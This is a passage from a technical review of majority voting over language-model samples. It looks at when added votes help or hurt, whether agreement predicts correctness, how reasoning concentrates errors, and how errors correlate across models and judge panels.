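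This failure is partly due to the gate's design, which chooses between a small vote and a large one and never goes back to a single sample. When six of eight samples agree, the large vote would nearly always return the same answer. So the gate can save samples, much as Adaptive-Consistency does, but can rarely avoid the harm of voting. Agreement was also a poor predictor of correctness on these questions. Across all 198 questions, when at least 75% of samples agreed, the winning answer was right 53% of the time for Qwen and 29% for Llama. Llama's answers with under 50% agreement were right slightly more often, at 30%. Bahuguna found no explanation for this.

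The entropy gate uses the model's confidence in each token to decide how many samples to vote over. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so low entropy means high confidence. If the average entropy was low, the gate returned the most common answer among four samples. Otherwise, it voted over 64. On the 151 test questions, it scored 31.8% for Qwen, the same as a single sample, and 30.5% for Llama, the same as always voting over 64. The average covered about 600 tokens of reasoning, only one of which was the answer, so the gate mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

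Bahuguna then measured the model's confidence in its answer letter on 12,672 new samples from Qwen. Even among samples that disagreed with the majority, the median odds of the chosen letter over the next best were at least 780 million to one. Across the whole test, 82% of right answers had very high odds, compared with 76% of wrong ones. Among samples of the same question, there was no detectable difference between right and wrong answers. The model's reasoning has apparently settled the choice by the time it writes the letter, so a voter can't use this confidence to decide which of two disagreeing samples to trust. Bahuguna did not build a gate from this measure, and it might still be of some use in a more complicated rule.

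### The corrections

The third version of Bahuguna's paper lists 24 corrections and disclosures, and the main count still holds after them. For example, the first version described ties as broken at random, but the code always picked the tied answer whose letter came first in the alphabet. With random tie-breaking, Qwen's backfire count ranged from 109 to 113 questions, compared with the published 112.

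In the first version of the paper, which passed peer review for a workshop, Bahuguna attributed both gates' failures to confidence that does not track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew this single explanation after finding that the entropy gate had measured the wrong thing.

The other concerns choosing the number of calls. Bahuguna rebuilt an estimator from Chen and colleagues' idea, which predicts the best number of calls from a few samples per question, and compared it with a simpler method. The paper's second version reported that the estimator did better with four or eight samples, but its files contained no record of the run. Bahuguna then repeated the comparison with 20 random draws and required each result to hold in at least 16. The result for four samples held in 8 draws, and the result for eight samples held in 14. The estimator's advantage is therefore unproven, although it was still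 slightly ahead on average.

The test should have been a fair one for the estimator, because it mixes easy and hard questions. Qwen's accuracy varied between questions about 25 times as much as it would if all were equally hard, and on 45 of the 198 questions it was right at most 5% or at least 95% of the time. Yet on the 151 questions, average accuracy stayed within a range of about half a point at every number of votes. A mixture of difficulties therefore allows the rise and fall that Chen and colleagues describe but does not guarantee it.

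### Hard for which model

Both of Bahuguna's models are small, and Llama's 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models, which write long hidden reasoning before they answer, but could not afford a fair test on a paid service. One was unavailable. Another answered only 65% of the time even with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, and the third, Qwen3.5-9B, used up limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens without producing an answer. Scoring only the completed answers would have biased the results toward questions the model finishes quickly.

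OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, from 2025, are larger. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, re-analysed public data in which each run took 50 samples of one question. They report the accuracy of single answers and the share of runs whose winning answer was wrong, which together give the gain from voting. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

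| Model | GPQA, one answer | GPQA, 50 votes | AIME, one answer | AIME, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4 | 48.0 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.2 | 51.6 | 26.0 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 55.0 | 58.1 | 37.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38.5 | 40.2 | 16.3 | 22.9 |

The most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of the GPQA runs, so larger models can also favour wrong answers. Voting still raised accuracy in every row. It added 4 to 7 points on the AIME competition problems and 1 to 3 on GPQA, although the models were right far less often on the AIME. Voting can therefore help even when accuracy is low, because wrong answers can spread more widely on the AIME than among GPQA's four options. The data are less reliable because 53 students on a graduate course each wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the sampling settings.

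Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a vote would fail if GPT-4.1 had the same 47.4% chance of answering each GPQA question correctly and its errors were spread evenly over the other options. The vote would then be wrong 0.6% of the time, but it was actually wrong 52% of the time. Using the model's accuracy on each question raises the prediction to 46%, so nearly all the failures come from questions on which the model is much less accurate than its average. Some of the rest probably come from errors that cluster on one attractive wrong option.

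Published voting curves for the strongest commercial models of 2026 are hard to find. The nearest substitute is *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026), which analysed 80 stored answers to each of 3,600 SuperGPQA questions, most of them graduate-level with ten options. The answers came from two open reasoning models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, the second at three levels of reasoning effort. With nine votes, accuracy ranged from 39.1% for gpt-oss-20b at low effort to 66.0% for Qwen. Going from 9 votes to 17 added between 0.19 and 0.56 percentage points. Raising gpt-oss-20b's effort from low to high added 8.6 points at nine votes, although the longer reasoning also uses more computing.

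These are averages, so they could hide losses on many questions, as Bahuguna's did. But accuracy was still rising slightly, with no sign of the fall that Chen and colleagues found. Gui and colleagues also show that the effect of voting depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other, so a record of which answers were right or wrong is not enough to predict it. If 8 of 20 stored answers are right and a vote draws 9 of the 20, the vote is right 20.5% of the time when the 12 wrong answers all agree, and 97.8% of the time when they all differ.

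The newest frontier models score in the mid-90s on GPQA Diamond. For a model with 95% accuracy, the modal answer is probably wrong on about ten of the 198 questions, and voting can add at most five percentage points. Bahuguna's test would show a backfire rate of a few per cent, on the same questions where it was 57% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The low rate would not mean that the problem is gone. In work by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova that Bahuguna cites, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got about nine in ten financial questions right. When the researchers reworded the questions, 60% of the models' errors stayed largely the same, and a vote is unlikely to correct errors like these.

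### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would use a current frontier model on questions that are hard for it, with single-answer accuracy between 20% and 80%. It would ask each question both with and without answer options. If voting does better without options, the spread of wrong answers matters more than difficulty.

With a hundred or more samples per question, half could be used to identify the modal answer and the other half to measure the effect of voting, which would keep luck from inflating the result as it inflated the perfect router's score. The token limit must be high enough for nearly every sample to finish. The records should include the count of every answer, as Gui and colleagues recommend, because the numbers of right and wrong answers alone leave the effect of voting uncertain.

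Six hundred questions would measure the average change to within about two points if the changes are spread as in the example of 37 and 63 questions. Somewhat more would be needed if they are spread more widely. The results should also show gains and losses separately at each number of votes. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) does this for methods that replace the vote's answer, counting the wrong answers each method corrects and the right ones it spoils. In its tests of three open reasoning models on competition maths, similar overall gains came with different numbers of spoiled answers.

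If more votes help on hard questions, average accuracy should keep rising as votes are added, and the gains should come from questions where the right answer was already narrowly the most common. If average accuracy peaks and then falls, losses on the other questions are outweighing those gains, and the best number of votes for that model is the number at the peak.

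## Whether agreement among samples shows that an answer is right

A vote over repeated samples gives a count as well as an answer. If 19 of 20 samples agree, a system might accept the answer without checking it. If the leading answer has only 6 of 20, the system might refer the question to a person. This works only if a model's answers vary widely when the model is likely to be wrong.

Agreement among samples would be strong evidence that an answer is right if Condorcet's assumptions held. When five independent voters, each right 66% of the time, all agree on a two-choice question, they are wrong only 3.5% of the time. The model in the earlier example of 60 easier and 40 harder questions also averages 66%, but when five of its samples agree, they are wrong 16% of the time. The samples may agree because the question is easy for the model or because the model keeps making the same mistake,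 and the vote count is the same in both cases.

### An audit of 265,000 samples

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well agreement predicts a correct vote, using the students' GPT-4.1 runs on GPQA Diamond and the AIME. Zhang and colleagues later re-analysed these runs. The students were told to use a temperature of 1, and their assignments overlapped, so an average of 2.5 students covered each combination of question, model and prompt type.

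Ding defines agreement as the share of a run's 50 samples that give the most common answer. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote was positive but modest in all twelve groups of runs, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. A value of 0 would mean that agreement carries no information about correctness, and a value near 1 would mean that it separates right votes from wrong ones almost perfectly. Agreement was less informative on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) than on the AIME (0.31 to 0.59), again probably because wrong answers scatter more widely there.

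The table shows what happens on GPQA if a system accepts every vote with at least 80% agreement. The last column gives approximate values calculated from Ding's other figures.

| Model | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 59% | 28% | 62% |
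| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the most agreement among its samples and gained the least from it. Its votes were wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when agreement was high, so high agreement was almost no reason for extra trust. Ding suggests that training a model further after it has learned to predict text may concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

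Agreement did help to save samples. A rule that stopped once the samples reached a consensus used 20 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. Agreement was less useful for choosing between models. When Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement questions to a larger model, accuracy peaked at 36%, while using GPT-4.1-mini for every question gave 40%.

The main weakness of the audit is that nobody recorded which version of each model answered, or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini on 48 GPQA questions, with recorded versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more (89% on average, compared with 82%), and 48% of each model's votes were correct. The 48 questions were too few to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well for the larger model. A minority of GPQA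 questions also seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so some confident answers look wrong when they are not.

Ding saw a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude models, with 10 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. For the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Only 58% of Opus 4.7's votes were right, far below the newest frontier models' scores on the full test. This small test may have been unusually hard because the prompt asked for a direct answer or because of which questions were chosen.

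### Agreement on a letter

Some of the agreement among samples on multiple-choice questions comes from the order of the options. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 more under each of two random reorderings. If samples agree on the content of an answer, the most common answer should stay the same when the options are reordered, but it did so on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose the letter D only about 15% of the time instead of 25%, whatever answer it stood for.

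Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. Avoiding one letter cannot explain this drop, because each letter was correct equally often before the shuffle. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

If the answer options were shuffled for each sample, a model's preference for a position would spread votes over different answers instead of concentrating them on one. Ding did not test this, and it would not help with questions that have no options.

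### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Agreement cannot reveal a mistake that every sample makes. Hexiang Tan, Fei Sun and colleagues studied such mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They drew fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent when the model's greedy answer was wrong and all fifteen samples meant the same thing as that answer. Larger models made these errors at least as often as smaller ones.

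They then tested four ways of detecting errors. One was semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Its score was the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing at random scores 0.5. It scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low score is almost inevitable, because samples that all mean the same thing have zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one. The other detectors, some of which do not rely on agreement, also had clear limits on self-consistent errors, which is more worrying. Adding a signal from a second model improved detection.

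Samples may agree on a wrong answer because the model favours it on that question. They may also agree more than this preference explains, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much. For each run in which a wrong answer won the vote, they used the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model was right and how its wrong votes were split among the wrong answers. They then simulated runs of independent samples with these proportions, kept those in which a wrong answer won, and compared their average agreement with the average in the corresponding real runs.

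For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA, but only 59% to 78% on the AIME. The rest may arise because each student who collected data wrote a different prompt. If some prompts led the model to answer 26 almost every time and others led it to answer 18, the pooled votes would look split even though each run was nearly unanimous. When Zhang and colleagues let the model's preferences among answers vary from run to run, the simulation produced more agreement than the real runs had.

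They also gave five open models of 9 to 122 billion parameters one fixed prompt and drew four runs of 32 samples per question. The simulation then accounted for all the wrong agreement in all ten comparisons. This is the expected result if voting is a search for the modal answer. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is less clear because the two datasets differ in both the models and the collection method.

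The most common answer can also change when another person asks the question, even if agreement is high. When two students asked GPT-4.1-mini the same questions, their most common answers differed 40% of the time on GPQA and 82% on the AIME. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one student's GPQA run agreed, the other student's run had a different most common answer 17% of the time. Agreement under one prompt therefore overstates how settled an answer is, and spreading the samples over several prompts should give a more accurate measure.

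### The same model with reasoning on and off

The long hidden reasoning that most recent models write might correct mistakes, so that samples agree only for good reasons, or it might lead every sample to the same mistake. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show which happens, because the two also differ in training and often in size.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided the problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. The 1,171 test questions came from MATH (500), the AIME (90), the AMC, an easier mathematics competition (83), GPQA Diamond (198) and MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question (300). Althoubi drew eight samples per question from each Qwen model in each mode, and eight from each of two Olmo reasoning models and two Gemma models without built-in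 reasoning, for 74,944 samples in all.

The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a question has n wrong samples and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers.

Suppose two of the eight samples are right, four say 26, one says 30 and one says 41. There are six wrong samples, so the index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. It is 1 if all six match and 0 if they all differ. Correct samples do not enter it, so it measures only how concentrated the errors are. Althoubi averaged it over all questions with at least two wrong samples:

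| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. Even without reasoning, errors on the multiple-choice tests were already concentrated on particular wrong options. If wrong GPQA answers were spread evenly across the three wrong options, the index would be 0.33, about half the observed value.

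The index is averaged over different questions in the two modes, because it uses only questions with two wrong samples and a more accurate model has fewer of them. On MATH, Qwen3-8B had 117 such questions with reasoning off and 25, presumably the hardest, with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that qualified in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.12, so the change in questions does not explain the rise.

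The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval excludes zero in only three of the nine matched comparisons, all on multiple-choice tests. Ten rises out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries if each were an independent coin toss, but these comparisons aren't independent, because they come from two closely related models answering the same questions.

Althoubi also points out that reasoning cut the number of different answers, for example from 522 to 339 for Qwen3-8B on MATH. This is weaker evidence, because the share of wrong samples fell from 16% to 4%, and a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers anyway.

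Results from the other models partly agree. On MATH, the index was higher for all four reasoning versions than for all four without reasoning. On GPQA, however, Gemma-3-27B, which has no built-in reasoning, scored above both Olmo reasoning models. Althoubi had recorded predictions that the smaller Olmo model would exceed a threshold based on Gemma-3-27B's scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but it fell just short on both. Models from different families differ enough to hide the effect, so the main evidence is the comparison within one set of weights.

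### Fewer questions at risk

If wrong answers match more often, a right answer with few votes should win less often. But reasoning also makes it rarer for the right answer to get few votes. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, since a vote rarely fails on the others. Averaged over the ten comparisons, these questions made up 37% of the total without reasoning and 14% with it. The share fell in every comparison. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 80% to 17% on the AIME but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA.

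For the remaining questions, Althoubi measured how often the vote picked the right answer when at least one sample, but fewer than half, had it. With reasoning on, the rate fell from 13% to 7% for Qwen3-8B and from 20% to 15% for Qwen3-32B. We would expect such a drop if reasoning made errors more concentrated, but the reasoning versions had so few of these questions that the difference could be chance.

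The two effects roughly cancel in the overall gain from voting. Across all eight versions, going from one sample to eight on MATH added 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 without it. But the models without reasoning started with about three times as many errors, so voting cut errors by 25% in both groups. Althoubi withdrew an earlier claim that voting helps non-reasoning models three times as much.

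Reasoning was also a better use of tokens than voting. On MATH, one answer from Qwen3-8B with reasoning took about 5,250 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time. A vote over eight answers without reasoning took about 9,600 tokens and was right 89.4% of the time. A developer who can turn reasoning on should probably do that before trying voting.

Althoubi calculated the chance that a right answer has higher agreement than a wrong one, to test whether agreement still indicates a model's uncertainty when reasoning is on. On the four tests other than MATH, taken together, turning reasoning on lowered this chance from 0.87 to 0.81 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.89 to 0.83 for Qwen3-32B. The loss is small, and agreement worked better without reasoning on only three of the five tests. On GPQA, the chance was about the same in both modes, at 0.74 for Qwen3-8B and 0.77 for Qwen3-32B.

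Lucky guesses limit how high these scores can go. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its usable GPQA answers right. If it knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and picks one of the four options at random on the rest, then K + (1 − K)/4 = 0.386, so K is 18%. More than half of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, and no signal from the model itself can distinguish those from unlucky ones. The best possible score would then be 0.735, while agreement scored 0.605. This is a rough guide because real models often have partial knowledge, but low scores on multiple-choice tests partly reflect guessing.

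### Weighting votes by confidence

Giving more weight to samples that show more confidence might keep a shared wrong answer from winning the vote. Althoubi took one signal from each of six families, such as the probability of the answer, the length of the reasoning and the use of hedging words, and used each as a vote weight. A seventh method combined all six. Across eight model versions and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat the plain vote after correction for multiple comparisons.

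The 280 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the weighted and plain votes differed on only 1.5% of the questions. An average combination had 234 questions, so the votes differed on about four of them, and even four wins out of four could be chance. The size of the effect is more informative. Where the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the other cases, weighting gained about 0.2 percentage points overall, which few users would notice.

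Zenn and Geiping (2026) offer an explanation in *When are likely answers right?*. Using models of up to 8 billion parameters, they compared the probability a model gives to a whole response with whether the response is right. Across different questions in one test, more probable responses were usually more often right. Among 32 responses to the same question, the correlation was negative as often as positive, and its average was above zero only on MATH. A weighted vote depends on this second correlation because it chooses between answers to one question. Weighting votes by probability often gave worse results than a plain vote. Wang and colleagues' weights and Bahuguna's gates had also been of little use.

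Reasoning can also reverse how a signal relates to correctness. When Althoubi fitted the six-signal combination to Qwen3-8B on MATH, a higher answer probability counted in favour of correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. As in Bahuguna's data, the reasoning may already have fixed the answer, so that the probability reflects only how firmly it was fixed. In Qwen3-32B, a higher probability counted against correctness in both modes, though much less with reasoning off.

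Confidence can still help separate easy questions from hard ones. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence rating and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its own answer being true. With so few questions, it is hard to tell which of the three measures is best.

### Whether longer reasoning scatters errors

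The most prominent evidence on the other side comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), in which Hägele, Gema and colleagues studied whether advanced AI systems are more likely to go wrong by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split a model's error into bias, which remains when they average its answers, and variance, which changes from sample to sample. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes average out completely.

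The experiments used Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, all with reasoning, and usually took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU, fixing software bugs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. This may reflect difficulty, since harder questions take longer. But when samples on the same question were split by length, error-incoherence was also higher in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

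At first sight this contradicts Althoubi, but the two studies measure different things. Suppose that each sample gives one answer, that a sample is right with probability p, and that two wrong samples match with probability C. With squared error, one of the measures Hägele and colleagues used, the total error on a question is 2(1 − p) and the squared bias is (1 − p)²(1 + C). The share of error due to variance is therefore

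error-incoherence = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + C)/2.

Incoherence falls when wrong answers match more often, but it rises when the model is right more often. Let p be the probability that an answer is right and C the probability that two wrong answers match. With p = 0.50 and C = 0.65, roughly the GPQA averages for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, incoherence is 0.59. With p = 0.63 and C = 0.77, the averages with reasoning, it is 0.67. Treating averages as if they described a single question is crude, but it shows that incoherence can rise even as errors become more concentrated.

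The studies also compare different things. Althoubi compares reasoning on with reasoning off, while Hägele and colleagues ran Qwen3 only with reasoning on and compared longer with shorter answers. Their comparison of answers to the same question does suggest that wrong answers scatter more when reasoning runs unusually long, because accuracy hardly changed and the formula then requires a lower C. But the length may be a symptom rather than a cause of the scatter, since a model that keeps rechecking a step will write more and may reach many different answers.

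When they gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. By the formula, that points to more matching errors, as Althoubi found. Althoubi also cites Soumya Ghosal and colleagues, who found that forcing models to reason past the point where they would normally stop made their answers more scattered and less accurate. Together, the results suggest that reasoning concentrates answers up to that point and scatters them beyond it, though nobody has yet measured the whole range in one experiment.

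The two studies agree on what voting can correct. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. Agreement cannot reveal this part of the error because every sample shares it.

### Testing agreement directly

A single experiment could measure both effects. It would run the same weights with reasoning off, with a small reasoning budget, at their natural reasoning length and past their natural stopping point. It should cover at least two model families and draw at least 30 samples per question in each setting, compared with Althoubi's eight. A fixed prompt, a recorded model version and freshly shuffled options would remove the problems in Ding's data. The experimenters could then calculate accuracy, the collision index and error-incoherence for each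 question from the full count of answers.

For anyone who relies on agreement, the most useful measurement would be how often answers with at least 80% agreement are wrong with reasoning on and off, using questions where single samples are about equally accurate in both settings. If reasoning makes agreement less trustworthy, this error rate should be higher with reasoning on. Distinguishing a 30% error rate from a 20% one takes about 300 high-agreement answers in each setting, more than GPQA Diamond has questions. If the rate is the same in both settings, the higher collision index matters little in practice, and the main effect of reasoning is that the model gets fewer questions wrong.

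## Whether different models make different mistakes

When a model keeps returning the same wrong answer, sampling it more does not help. The natural remedy is to use voters that make different mistakes. A developer can give copies of one model different instructions, combine models from different companies, or keep the same voters and weight their votes differently.

### One model in several roles

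Giving copies of a model different roles is the easiest option, because it takes only a few extra lines of prompt. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026), researchers told three copies of Qwen2.5-14B to act as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Each copy wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning on each of 100 GSM8K questions. A separate model then converted each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

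The average similarity between the three roles was 0.888, and 0.904 on 100 harder MATH problems. The researchers conclude that the roles change the phrasing but hardly the content, so three copies provide about as much diversity as two independent ones. They base the figure of two on the embeddings' effective rank, 2.17 out of a possible 3. But any three embeddings whose pairwise similarity is 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2, so this is the same measurement in another form.

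Copies can also write very similar texts and still make different errors. Two solutions to the same word problem will mention the same objects, prices and sums, and may look alike even if only one is right. Finding out what the roles contribute would require the same similarity figure for three copies without roles and for three different models.

The researchers' own experiments suggest that text similarity is a poor guide to useful diversity. They let the copies read parts of each other's reasoning and gave more weight to the copy whose text differed most from the rest. This method scored 87% on GSM8K, compared with 84% for self-consistency with five samples, but in a second run on the same questions both scored 85%. With a different embedding model, the weighted method scored 80% on 50 questions and self-consistency scored 86%.

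Giving agents personalities lowered accuracy in Ferreira and colleagues' debates. In the students' runs, though, differently worded prompts often changed GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer, so varying the prompts can at least spread the votes across different answers. This helps only if it spreads wrong votes more than right ones.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

Different models have different weights and often different training data, so they can disagree more than samples from a single model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement using the stored answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same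 wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

Every Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they guessed at random. The models tested did so 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. All pairs of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on Helm matched more often than chance.

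Voting is harder when two wrong votes match about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, this happens if one of them attracts about 75% of the wrong votes and the other two split the rest. The right answer then needs more than 43% of all votes to win a large poll, compared with just over 25% if the wrong votes were spread evenly.

Mixing models still seems to produce more varied errors than resampling one model does. Althoubi's collision index, which measures the same kind of match between samples of one model, was 0.59 to 0.77 on a test with ten options, well above the 0.42 between different models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The comparison is rough, because the leaderboard includes many weak models whose errors are closer to random guesses.

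Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models match most. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised the match by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6 points. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, but accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models. So the most accurate models, which one would most like to combine, also make the most similar errors.

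Part of that effect may come from errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong on a question, two accurate models will both give the true answer, which counts as a shared mistake. Accurate models make few other errors, so faulty questions would make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

Shared errors also make a model less reliable at checking another model's answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was strongest for models from the grader's own developer, but it also occurred for models from other companies.

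### Why a panel can lose to its best member

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how these shared errors affect a vote among nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a situation. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tests, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. In RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses to a prompt.

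Each test had 1,000 items. Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors and put the average into the formula for the effective number of votes. In a simulation run for comparison, each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Best judge | Panel of nine | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
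| SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong.

Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made no difference. Asking for a chain of thought raised the correlation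 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Reasoning also made a single model's errors more alike in Althoubi's data.

The human labels are a weak point of the three language tests, because many items are ambiguous and a judge that sides with a reasonable minority counts as wrong. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. The effective number of votes was still only 2.7 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also attributes just 6.8% of the gap on MNLI to shared difficulty, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss questions that are easy for people and hard for every model.

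The comparison with the best judge also needs care, because Kohli used the answer key to identify that judge. Kohli's error rates imply that the judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear gain for anyone who didn't know which model to trust.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the models' errors are independent. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, on questions with two options. The vote is right when both weaker models are right (49%) or when the strong model and exactly one weaker model are right (42% × 0.9 = 37.8%), for a total of 86.8%. If the two weaker models are equally accurate, the vote beats the strong model only when each is right more than 75% of the time.

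In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attribute this gap to correlated errors and report that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But much of the gap may be due to differences in the models' accuracy, which ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged 74.6%. The vote beat all but the four strongest models, whose votes counted no more than those of the weakest.

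For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised rule can recover them. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, since 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The models clearly did not guess on most questions, but where only one or two were right, a lucky guess is a plausible explanation.

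### When every model is wrong

Any rule that picks one of the models' answers has a limit. The rule can be a vote, a judge or a router, which is a program that decides which model should handle each question. If every model is wrong on a question, every available answer is wrong, so whatever the rule picks is wrong too. Let β be the co-failure rate, the share of questions on which this happens. The accuracy of the rule can then be at most

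1 − β.

This limit is the pool's coverage, and only a perfect judge would reach it. If the best single model has accuracy *a*, any such rule can improve on it by at most 1 − β − *a*.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that this limit is old, and that a developer can estimate it from one set of graded answers before building anything. The usual practice is to look at the correlation between pairs of models instead. Chen proves that with three or more models, these correlations do not determine the co-failure rate. His counterexample fits into four questions with two options each. Here are the models that get each question wrong in two pools of three models:

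| Question | Wrong in pool X | Wrong in pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one question in four. Independent errors would give the same rate, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, is 0% in X and 25% in Y. A majority vote still does worse in X, where it gets one question right, than in Y, where it gets three. Pool Y would be better for someone who can only count votes, but a reliable checker would make X the better choice.

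Chen then measured co-failure in a pool of 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as many small open models. Some tests used only part of the pool:

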